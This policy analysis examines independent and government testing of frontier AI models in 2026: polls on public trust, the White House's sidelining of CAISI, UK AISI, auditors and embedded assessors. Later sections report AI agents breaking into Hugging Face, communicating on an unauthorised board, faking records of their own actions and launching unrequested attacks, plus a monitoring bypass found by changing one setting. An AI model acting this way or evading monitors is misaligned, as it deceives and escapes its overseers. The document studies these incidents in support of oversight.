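Polls show strong support for testing before release, though the level of support varies. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked Americans who should carry out safety tests (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). A year later, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about voluntary and compulsory tests (*AI Toplines*, 2026). That same month, the polling firm Verasight asked about outside review (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The most recent figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

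| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025, US adults | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AIPI | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Whether government testing of advanced models should be voluntary or required | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
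| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

The Gallup figures add up to more than 100 per cent because people could choose more than one tester. Far more people chose independent experts than the government, which suggests that independence matters to them. Gallup offered the two as separate choices, so we can't tell how people would rate an expert institute inside government, such as UK AISI or CAISI.

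AIPI asked about such testing more directly. It told voters that the federal government had been working with companies to test advanced models for national security risks, and gave one argument for this and one against. Of those polled, 59 per cent supported the testing, 23 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were not sure. Support was well below the 89 per cent Verasight found, but the two polls differed in several ways. Verasight asked about independent evaluators and gave respondents no option to say they were unsure, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to distrust of government.

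The AIPI poll is the best direct evidence on voluntary schemes, and it shows that most voters would prefer compulsory testing, including 70 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans. But the institute campaigns for stronger rules, and it mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks in its questions before asking for an opinion. In one question, it also told voters that officials were "considering" an executive order on reviewing models, eight days after Trump had signed one. Many respondents may not have known that a voluntary process already existed.

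British polls also show public support for compulsion. In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen surveyed a representative panel for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. More than 75 per cent wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey published in December 2025, 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. In a poll commissioned by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material, four in five wanted mandatory testing for AI-related harms before release, according to Figueiredo's *AI-specific regulation backed by four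 in five UK adults, survey shows* (2026).

### Wanting a test and trusting the tested product

None of these answers shows that people would trust a model that had passed. People may want testing because they distrust AI companies, and they might still distrust a model that passes. The Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent wanted independent standards fits this pattern, since 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Demand for testing could therefore stay high however many tests take place.

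The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people whether they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under various conditions. Averaged across the conditions, 83 per cent agreed. The condition closest to a government test, that "it is assured by an independent third party", came last, though a large majority (74 per cent) still agreed. More people said this of being able to keep their data out of the system (86 per cent), having a human able to overrule it (84 per cent) and monitoring its accuracy and reliability (84 per cent).

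On a similar question in the British survey of November 2024, 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). Laws and regulation cover much more than testing, and they don't include voluntary tests.

These answers are people's predictions about themselves, which are often inaccurate. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that an outside check would help, and few would say that it made them trust a product less.

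The Melbourne researchers also found that people tended to trust AI more if they thought existing safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations developing and using AI. In the researchers' statistical model, this link had a strength of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI and −0.08 for worrying about its risks. They conclude that institutions are the strongest driver of trust. But they asked each person everything at the same time, so they can't show which belief came first. A person who trusts easily will probably trust AI, the law and technology companies alike. We therefore can't tell from this result what would happen if a government tested one more model.

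### Experiments with labels

An experiment can better test whether a check raises trust by showing people a product with and without evidence that it was checked. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on labelling AI, cites two studies of this kind.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an auditor had examined an AI system. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, especially in high-stakes scenarios. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but it did less for worries about how well the system worked.

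*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) was less encouraging. Seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Both studies used labels for AI applications in imagined situations. A government report on a frontier model is harder to summarise in a label, since it may contain good results on safeguards and bad results on hacking ability. Still, the second study points to a likely weakness in the fourth premise, because people may judge a test mainly by what they think of the tester.

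### Trust in the government behind the test

If so, American testers have a problem that better science won't solve. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. Its report, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In 2024, when Biden was president, 54 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in the government. In 2026, with Trump in office, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans did.

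Trust in official information has reversed in the same way. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. It found that 44 per cent trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Since 2024 the share had risen from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fallen from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. In the poll's full report, *State of the facts 2026*, only about a fifth of adults said that verification by a federal agency would make them very likely to consider information factual, and about a third said it would not make them likely to.

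Nothing the testers did could explain swings this large. CAISI kept testing models for the same main security risks under both presidents. A pass that reassured many Democrats in 2024 might reassure fewer of them now, and another change of president could reverse this. Handing the matter to the other party would not help much either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job of handling AI.

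Trust in companies has not risen as testing has expanded either. CAISI signed three more developers in 2026, but the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Testing may still have helped, since trust might have fallen further without it, and Gallup asked about all businesses that use AI, not only AI developers. But the decline suggests that any effect on public trust was too small to outweigh everything else people heard about AI that year.

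### Users who judge the tester

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study when trust would lead to safer products. In the model, users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers pay for safety or skip it, and regulators enforce the rules or cut corners. In all three groups, people tend to copy whoever is doing better.

With the values that Alalawi and colleagues mostly use, a user gains 4 from a safe system and gains less, or is harmed, from an unsafe one. Safety costs a developer 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator catches it. The regulator receives funding of 4 when a user adopts AI. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 if testing is cheap and 5 if testing is expensive.

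Suppose first that users don't look at how well the regulator works. The regulator is then funded whether or not it does its job, so it always gains more by cutting corners. Without enforcement, developers stop paying for safety. Users adopt AI only if even an unsafe system benefits them. Heavier penalties for developers change nothing, because nobody imposes them.

Alalawi and colleagues then add discerning users, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding. The table gives a regulator's average earnings when half of users are willing to adopt AI and all developers work safely.

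| Users | Cost of enforcement | Regulator enforces | Regulator cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the regulator's record | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Discerning | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Discerning | 5 | −3 | 0 |

Discerning users can bring about the best outcome, with effective regulators, safe products and full trust, only when enforcement is cheap. When it is expensive, the funding never covers the cost, and these users may even miss out on AI that would have benefited them despite its flaws. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for the capacity to test, and they point to Britain's investment in its institute. Governments could also reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but in the model this can lead to a cycle in which developers behave, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop looking, and unsafe products return.

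The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, users know the regulator's reputation before they choose, which is hard to reconcile with the Australian figures. Its regulators also earn their money from adoption, whereas UK AISI and CAISI are public bodies whose budgets do not depend directly on how many people use chatbots. Most importantly, its regulators can punish developers. If the loss of 1.5 fell to zero, safety would only be a cost, and developers would have no reason to pay for it. A voluntary tester cannot impose fines, so developers would need another incentive, such as the risk of losing customers after a bad report, which exists only if customers see the report.

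Bashir and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier model, have since studied users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check its behaviour, at a cost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer earns 4 each time a user uses its product, safety costs it 0.5 each time, there is no fine, and the user may use the product up to ten times. If the user checks every time and leaves after one bad experience, an unsafe developer earns 4 in total and a safe one earns 35. If the user never checks, the unsafe developer earns 40 and the safe one still earns 35.

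If users trust completely, a developer therefore gains by cutting corners. Over the long run, the model settles into one of three states: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that everybody uses, or safe products that everybody uses. The third arises when penalties for unsafe work exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Clear published test results would help by making checks easier. A bare announcement that a government had tested an AI system might have the opposite effect if it persuaded people to stop checking.

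### False reassurance

The main objection to using tests to build trust is that people may take "tested by the government" to mean "safe", although the testers looked only for certain dangers in one version of the model. They might then use the model for things nobody tested, such as medical advice, or stop checking its work.

The invented example gives a rough idea of when this would do more harm than good. An honest pass reduced the chance that a model was dangerous from 10 to 4.5 per cent. If harm grows in proportion to use, a pass still reduces expected harm unless use rises to more than about 2.2 times its previous level. If pressure turns half of the fails into passes, an increase in use of about 35 per cent would cancel that reduction. This calculation leaves out the benefits of extra use, but it shows why a weak test can do more harm when people trust it than when they ignore it.

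UK AISI can reply that it never set out to certify models as safe. This answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of causing harm, because newspapers and sales staff can repeat its findings without the caveats. Defenders of testing have a stronger reply, which is that without it people would rely on what developers say about their own products, and those claims can be falsely reassuring too.

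To reduce the risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if they stop holding. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month, which shows why an expiry date would be useful. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief look at one system from a deep inspection of the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet do an audit at either of the top two levels.

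These safeguards work only for people who read beyond the headline. Some evidence suggests that the public is less gullible than the objection assumes. When Verasight asked in June 2026 whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the US government and 14 per cent chose the developer, Anthropic. The other 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. For now, false reassurance is probably a greater danger among companies and public agencies that buy AI, because a salesperson can show them a government test result and they may have nobody on staff who can say what it covered.

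## Independence and publication: who tests and who sees the results

A bank that reads a government test result needs to know whether anyone could have changed it and whether the testers withheld other results. In 2026 the American testers lost two directors, largely stopped publishing and became more closely tied to the White House. The British testers kept publishing but still needed the companies' permission to test.

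### What the two words mean

An independent testing body is one that nobody with a stake in the results can control. The developer has a stake because it wants to sell the model. Politicians may have a stake because they want to help a company they like, punish one they don't, or avoid bad news. An independent body can choose the tests and report a bad result without the developer's consent, and without fearing that a minister will rewrite its report or dismiss its director.

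Elected officials should have a say in public testers' priorities, because they fund the testers and answer to voters for how the money is spent. A minister can properly tell an institute to study hacking first, but the institute has lost its independence if the minister tells it to leave out a bad result about one company's model.

Publication can cover a test's methods, its results and what the developer or the government did afterwards. The methods include which version the testers had, which protections were on and what counted as success. Results without methods can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they would have missed a serious mistake made along the way.

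A testing scheme can have either independence or publication without the other. OpenAI published many results in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but it chose the tests and wrote the text itself. Government specialists who test a model in a classified setting may be independent of the developer, but outsiders cannot read their findings. Secrecy also makes independence harder to check, because the public cannot distinguish a tester with nothing to report from one ordered to keep quiet.

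### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026, but within days the White House asked him to resign. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later reported that some officials blamed the request on the administration's feud with the company.

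Both explanations could be true. A director who has just left a developer might test its models too leniently, and a government could reasonably require a waiting period first. But such a rule would apply to former employees of every company, and officials would check it before appointing anyone. Removing one man after he had started, during a dispute with his former employer, showed his successors that the White House could easily remove them too.

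Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described his appointment as interim from the start. If that is right, his departure is poor evidence of political interference. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

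Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law that would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law could also limit the grounds on which the White House can dismiss the director.

### The halt to publication

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. By the afternoon of 11 May, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department and the White House did not immediately explain why. In June, the Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing the executive order.

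About a week after President Trump signed that order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies. The Journal did not name its sources for this account either. In the statement the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

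The officials may have worried that CAISI would publish something useful to attackers, since security agencies had just gained a larger role in testing. But some of the Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control model testing. They said that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say in it, and that some officials were upset because the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI already did.

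OpenAI was among the companies that defended CAISI, and it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have defended its own tester because it values competent work, and it had already used CAISI's findings to fix ChatGPT Agent. It may also prefer civilian scientists it knows to security officials who could try to delay a release.

The halt was supposed to last only while the government implemented the order. Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Some findings about Chinese models became public after the June instruction, including the joint result with UK AISI on Kimi K3 in July. The restriction may therefore have applied mainly to American models, the ones CAISI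 can test before release.

### Who the American testers answer to

In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information on the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. In an article dated 8 November on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

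The Information relied on an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce Department official, and the Associated Press on two unnamed former government officials. Because current and former officials gave similar accounts, a shift towards the White House is fairly likely. How it would work is less certain, because one report describes a planned transfer of three people and the other an informal request. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

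Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They gave no example of an altered finding, but one would be hard to detect now that publication has halted. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the testers more attention and money. That is plausible, since the centre is a small office that other agencies had been pushing aside. The attention and money would help it do more tests, but one of the officials who had reportedly told it to stop publishing also gained influence over it.

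The White House then confirmed on 19 November that Cairncross had left the government. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) cites conflicting accounts from unnamed officials, who said that the president's chief of staff had pushed him out, that he lacked strong cyber credentials, or that he left on good terms. None of them mentioned the testing centre. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. A permanent director needs approval from the Senate, which Democrats will control from January 2027, and senators can then ask a nominee whether the centre may publish again.

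### The framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the early-access framework under the June 2026 order was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it was unclassified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the scheme might cover, had reviewed a draft and so knew more about its rules than the public did.

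Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified explanation of how the government restricts access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked for a framework in law, so that companies and customers could understand the rules.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). This overstates what the order itself allows, since developers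 can decline to take part, but the group's complaint about secrecy is stronger. A White House spokesperson replied that the documents being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

In September the two sides reached an agreement, but at the end of October the administration declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small website that links to the letter, describes what the list contains:

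- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, which the government offered as the record of the scheme's legal authority.
- Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

The emails began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access to a powerful model before they had finished the rules for granting it.

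The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers classified information. That appears to conflict with the August description of the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the August description may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

### How the British institute compares

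UK AISI has published much more, including its 2026 results for Mythos Preview and the two Astra models, and an account of the July incident in its own cyber evaluation. These publications disclose how many attempts the models had and which defences the testers had switched off.

UK AISI publishes less about the consequences of its testing. Most public information about the fixes that followed its 2025 work with OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot tell how many findings UK AISI chose not to publish.

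CAISI also has much less money than UK AISI. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, implying a UK budget of roughly $80 million. If each member of staff cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. A tester with little money also depends more on developers, since it may need them to supply computing power, software tools and engineers who can explain odd results.

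But a larger budget does not give UK AISI a right to see companies' models, and a company that dislikes its reports can stop sharing them. This gives the institute a reason to soften its reports, though there is some evidence that it has not done so. In September it published the unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release. One company's behaviour over three months cannot show how others would respond to a more critical report.

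UK AISI is not independent of politicians either. Ministers set its budget and decide what it studies, and it has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. British ministers have not publicly ordered it to stop publishing, but if a future government wanted to do so, UK AISI would be no better protected than CAISI.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing some test results would help criminals. Readers could use a full report on a jailbreak to get past a model's protections, and a record of a successful simulated attack may contain steps that work against real networks. Describing CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaws would have been dangerous.

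Rivals could also learn from a report on an unreleased model what it can do and when it will reach the market. This risk matters more when testing is voluntary, because a company that fears exposure can decline to take part. Governments may therefore have to keep results secret to get access to the model at all.

Publishing details of a test can also ruin it. Models are trained on text from the internet, so if UK AISI published a map of one of its simulated networks, later models might learn the route before being tested. The institute could not quickly replace a simulation as elaborate as Zero Energy. Publishing the American threshold would create a similar problem, because a developer could train a model to score just below it.

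The government has some reason to keep even the list of trusted partners secret. It says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. Publishing them could also help a thief who wanted an unreleased model find, for example, an electricity company with a copy or a login.

These reasons apply well to attack methods, test tasks and names, but less well to the rules of the scheme. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish how long officials may take to decide whether a model qualifies, what they may do with a developer's data, and what grounds they use to choose partners. The seven withheld pages may mix such rules with sensitive details. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part for release, but outsiders can't check this.

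Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In those areas, secrecy can keep useful information from the public while doing little to prevent attacks. For example, patients would benefit from knowing that a model gives poor medical advice, and anyone who learned this would be unlikely to use it to attack a hospital.

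### Publishing part of a result

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels of disclosure for an outside review of a developer: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The American framework is near the bottom of this scale because officials have confirmed little beyond its existence.

A summary can leave out the dangerous parts. UK AISI, for example, reported the number of successful attacks on a simulated network but not the commands the model used. Testers can also give a fuller version to people who can keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the complete one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The senators similarly asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex.

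Delaying publication makes sense for information that is dangerous only for a while. Testers could publish their main results on the day the model is released, security flaws after the developer has fixed them, and test tasks once they are no longer in use. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent became public in September 2025, after OpenAI had fixed them, and the description was still useful to other developers.

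Whoever decides what to remove from a published evaluation may remove whatever is embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator controls the text and states whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A public institute could apply the same rule to its own government. It could also fix the publication date before testing begins. Otherwise officials could release good results promptly and leave bad ones in review, and readers would give each published pass too much credit.

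### Private auditors

If government testers cannot publish freely, private ones may be able to. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The lowest of their assurance levels, which they recommend for frontier AI in general, matches the best current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system.

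They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as well as the model. For example, a first-level auditor might confirm that a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, while a second-level auditor might also look at how the company protects the model from theft and who can overrule its safety staff.

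Developers can currently exert strong influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

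Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain from a larger market for audits, so their claim that audits are urgently needed deserves close scrutiny. This conflict of interest does little to weaken their proposals for policing auditors, which would constrain their own employers.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Government testers have mostly examined finished or nearly finished models from outside. Such testing misses dangers that arise while the developer is still using the model internally, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

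METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, made the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. METR thought some of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

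In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They still published a detailed account on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had successfully faked records of their own actions, though on a small scale.

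Ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, cited that report in a 15 September letter asking Congress to require independent oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They argued that the country could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. With six days of access, a private group had given Congress evidence the public was not getting from CAISI, whose reports had been halted.

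In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit to as much.

Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to the government if the developer failed to deal with them.

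Assessors may see valuable secrets that have nothing to do with their task, and engineers must take time to help them. A developer may also fear that the assessors will uncover something illegal. Working on site reduces the risk to secrets because the company can control the devices and stop material leaving the building. However, assessors who spend months beside the staff they assess can come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating the assessors would help, although each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

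### Who pays, who chooses and who can end access

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | US government | Developer |
| UK AISI | British government | British government | Developer |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Auditor under the Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Developer can change auditor but must hire one every year |
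| Embedded assessor under the September pledges | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Developer |

A developer that pays an auditor can influence the result without asking for anything, because both know that the auditor could lose future work. An auditor that earns $2 million a year and expects to keep the work for five years risks losing the remaining $8 million if it reports a serious fault in the first year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. All the developers could contribute to a shared fund, and an outside body could assign an auditor to each company. The auditor's income would then depend much less on pleasing the company it examines.

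Publicly funded testers don't depend on developers for their salaries, but they are exposed to political pressure. In the United States, the White House could remove the government testers' director and halt their reports. It cannot dismiss the director of a private group such as METR, but Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse that group access to their models. A developer or a government would find it harder to hide a bad result if several testers with different funders had examined the same model.

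The entries in the last column of the table are nearly all the same. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power, banking and meat production as industries where assessors already work on site. American law gives those assessors their access, and a bank cannot remove its examiner after a critical report. The September pledges have no such legal backing. A contract could make withdrawal harder by requiring several months' notice and a public explanation, but a developer determined to end an assessment could still do so.

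Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press story what role remains for government testing if companies are building their own evaluation systems. Officials still know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private assessors do not, and they can compare models from rival companies that would never show each other their systems. Private assessors also need somewhere to take a serious warning that a company ignores. In the United States the natural place is CAISI, which at the end of 2026 had a part-time acting director and no power to act on such a warning.

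## Innovation: delay, deterrence and better products

Government testing can affect a developer's work in four ways. It can add delay, measured as the number of days a test postpones a release. It can have a chilling effect, in which developers abandon, shrink or move projects because they expect scrutiny. It can redirect effort, as developers spend staff time and computing power on a test instead of something else. It can also improve products, if testers find flaws that the developer then fixes.

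Critics who say that testing "slows innovation" may mean that it delays releases, deters companies from building some models, or redirects developers' effort. Each claim needs different evidence. Release dates can show delays, but deterrence leaves almost no evidence because companies rarely announce the models they decided not to build. The effects can also offset each other, since a test that postpones a release by a week might prevent a longer withdrawal of the model later.

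AI companies have redirected staff and computing power to safety work, but this is hard to attribute to government testing. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It later promised government testers a large amount of computing power and engineers to work with them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to about 1,000 chips running for 29 days, to search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Both companies would probably have done most of this safety work without a government test.

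### David Sacks's case against review

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made the best-known case against government review. Six days after Trump signed the June 2026 order, Sacks warned against an "FDA for AI" and said of the American lead over China that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The argument below is his, except for a point about investment that others have added.

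Specialists need days or weeks to review a model, and a company cannot recover that time if its rivals keep working. Uncertainty about the outcome also deters investors. *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that training a frontier model is extremely expensive and that most of the commercial return comes just after release, so an unplanned wait for approval cuts into the most valuable weeks. Finally, voluntary testing could become mandatory in practice. Sacks raised this worry the night before Trump was due to sign the first draft and added that future administrations could abuse the system, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

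Sacks does not object to companies being careful. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that in September Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather have product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, than an approval regime. Liability gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, but it works less well for hacking, because a hospital that loses its records to an unknown criminal may never learn which model the criminal used.

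### When a test postpones a release

Testing need not delay a release, because the developer can do other work while the test runs. The added delay is the larger of zero and T − A, where T is the length of the test in days and A is the number of days of access the testers have before the planned release.

| Length of test (T) | Access before planned release (A) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 |
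| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 7 days | 10 days | 0 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |

The median model to top Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, held the lead for about seven weeks. A developer that released a model 20 days late while its rivals kept to their dates would therefore lose about two-fifths of a typical lead. If every developer waited 20 days, each would keep its full lead, but customers would get every model 20 days later. Developers thus have more to lose from testing if their rivals don't test too.

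The formula is accurate only if the planned date is when the developer would have released the model without a test. Suppose a model is ready on 1 June, but the developer expects a 30-day test and plans the release for 1 July. The test appears to add no delay, although customers have waited an extra 30 days for the model. If developers allow for the window in their schedules, as Skadden suggests they consider doing, the formula could miss delays in this way.

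On the other hand, developers seldom release a model as soon as they finish training it. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview. A government test that runs during those weeks doesn't delay the release, provided the testers have a version close to the final one. If the developer retrains the model during the test, the testers may have to start again.

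Under the June 2026 order, any wait for the NSA to decide whether a model qualifies adds to T. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer therefore has to count A back from that release, not from the public launch.

Fixing the flaws that testers find can delay a release further. If testers find a serious flaw on the last day and the developer needs a week to fix it, the release is delayed by a week. Without testing, the developer would have sold a flawed product or found the flaw later, though critics could still blame testing for the delay.

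### How long tests take

Most of the outside tests with a known length took less than 30 days. They ranged from less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to three weeks for METR's work at Anthropic, to more than 20 working days, or about four weeks, for the assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe. UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 took months, but neither side has reported that it delayed the two product launches that took place during that time.

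If testing begins 10 days before release, a six-day test adds no delay and a test of 20 working days adds about 18 days. Nearly all of these tests could have finished before release if the developer had given access four weeks ahead. This supports the view that starting early matters more than cutting the maximum window, though a developer can start early only if it knows it will need a test.

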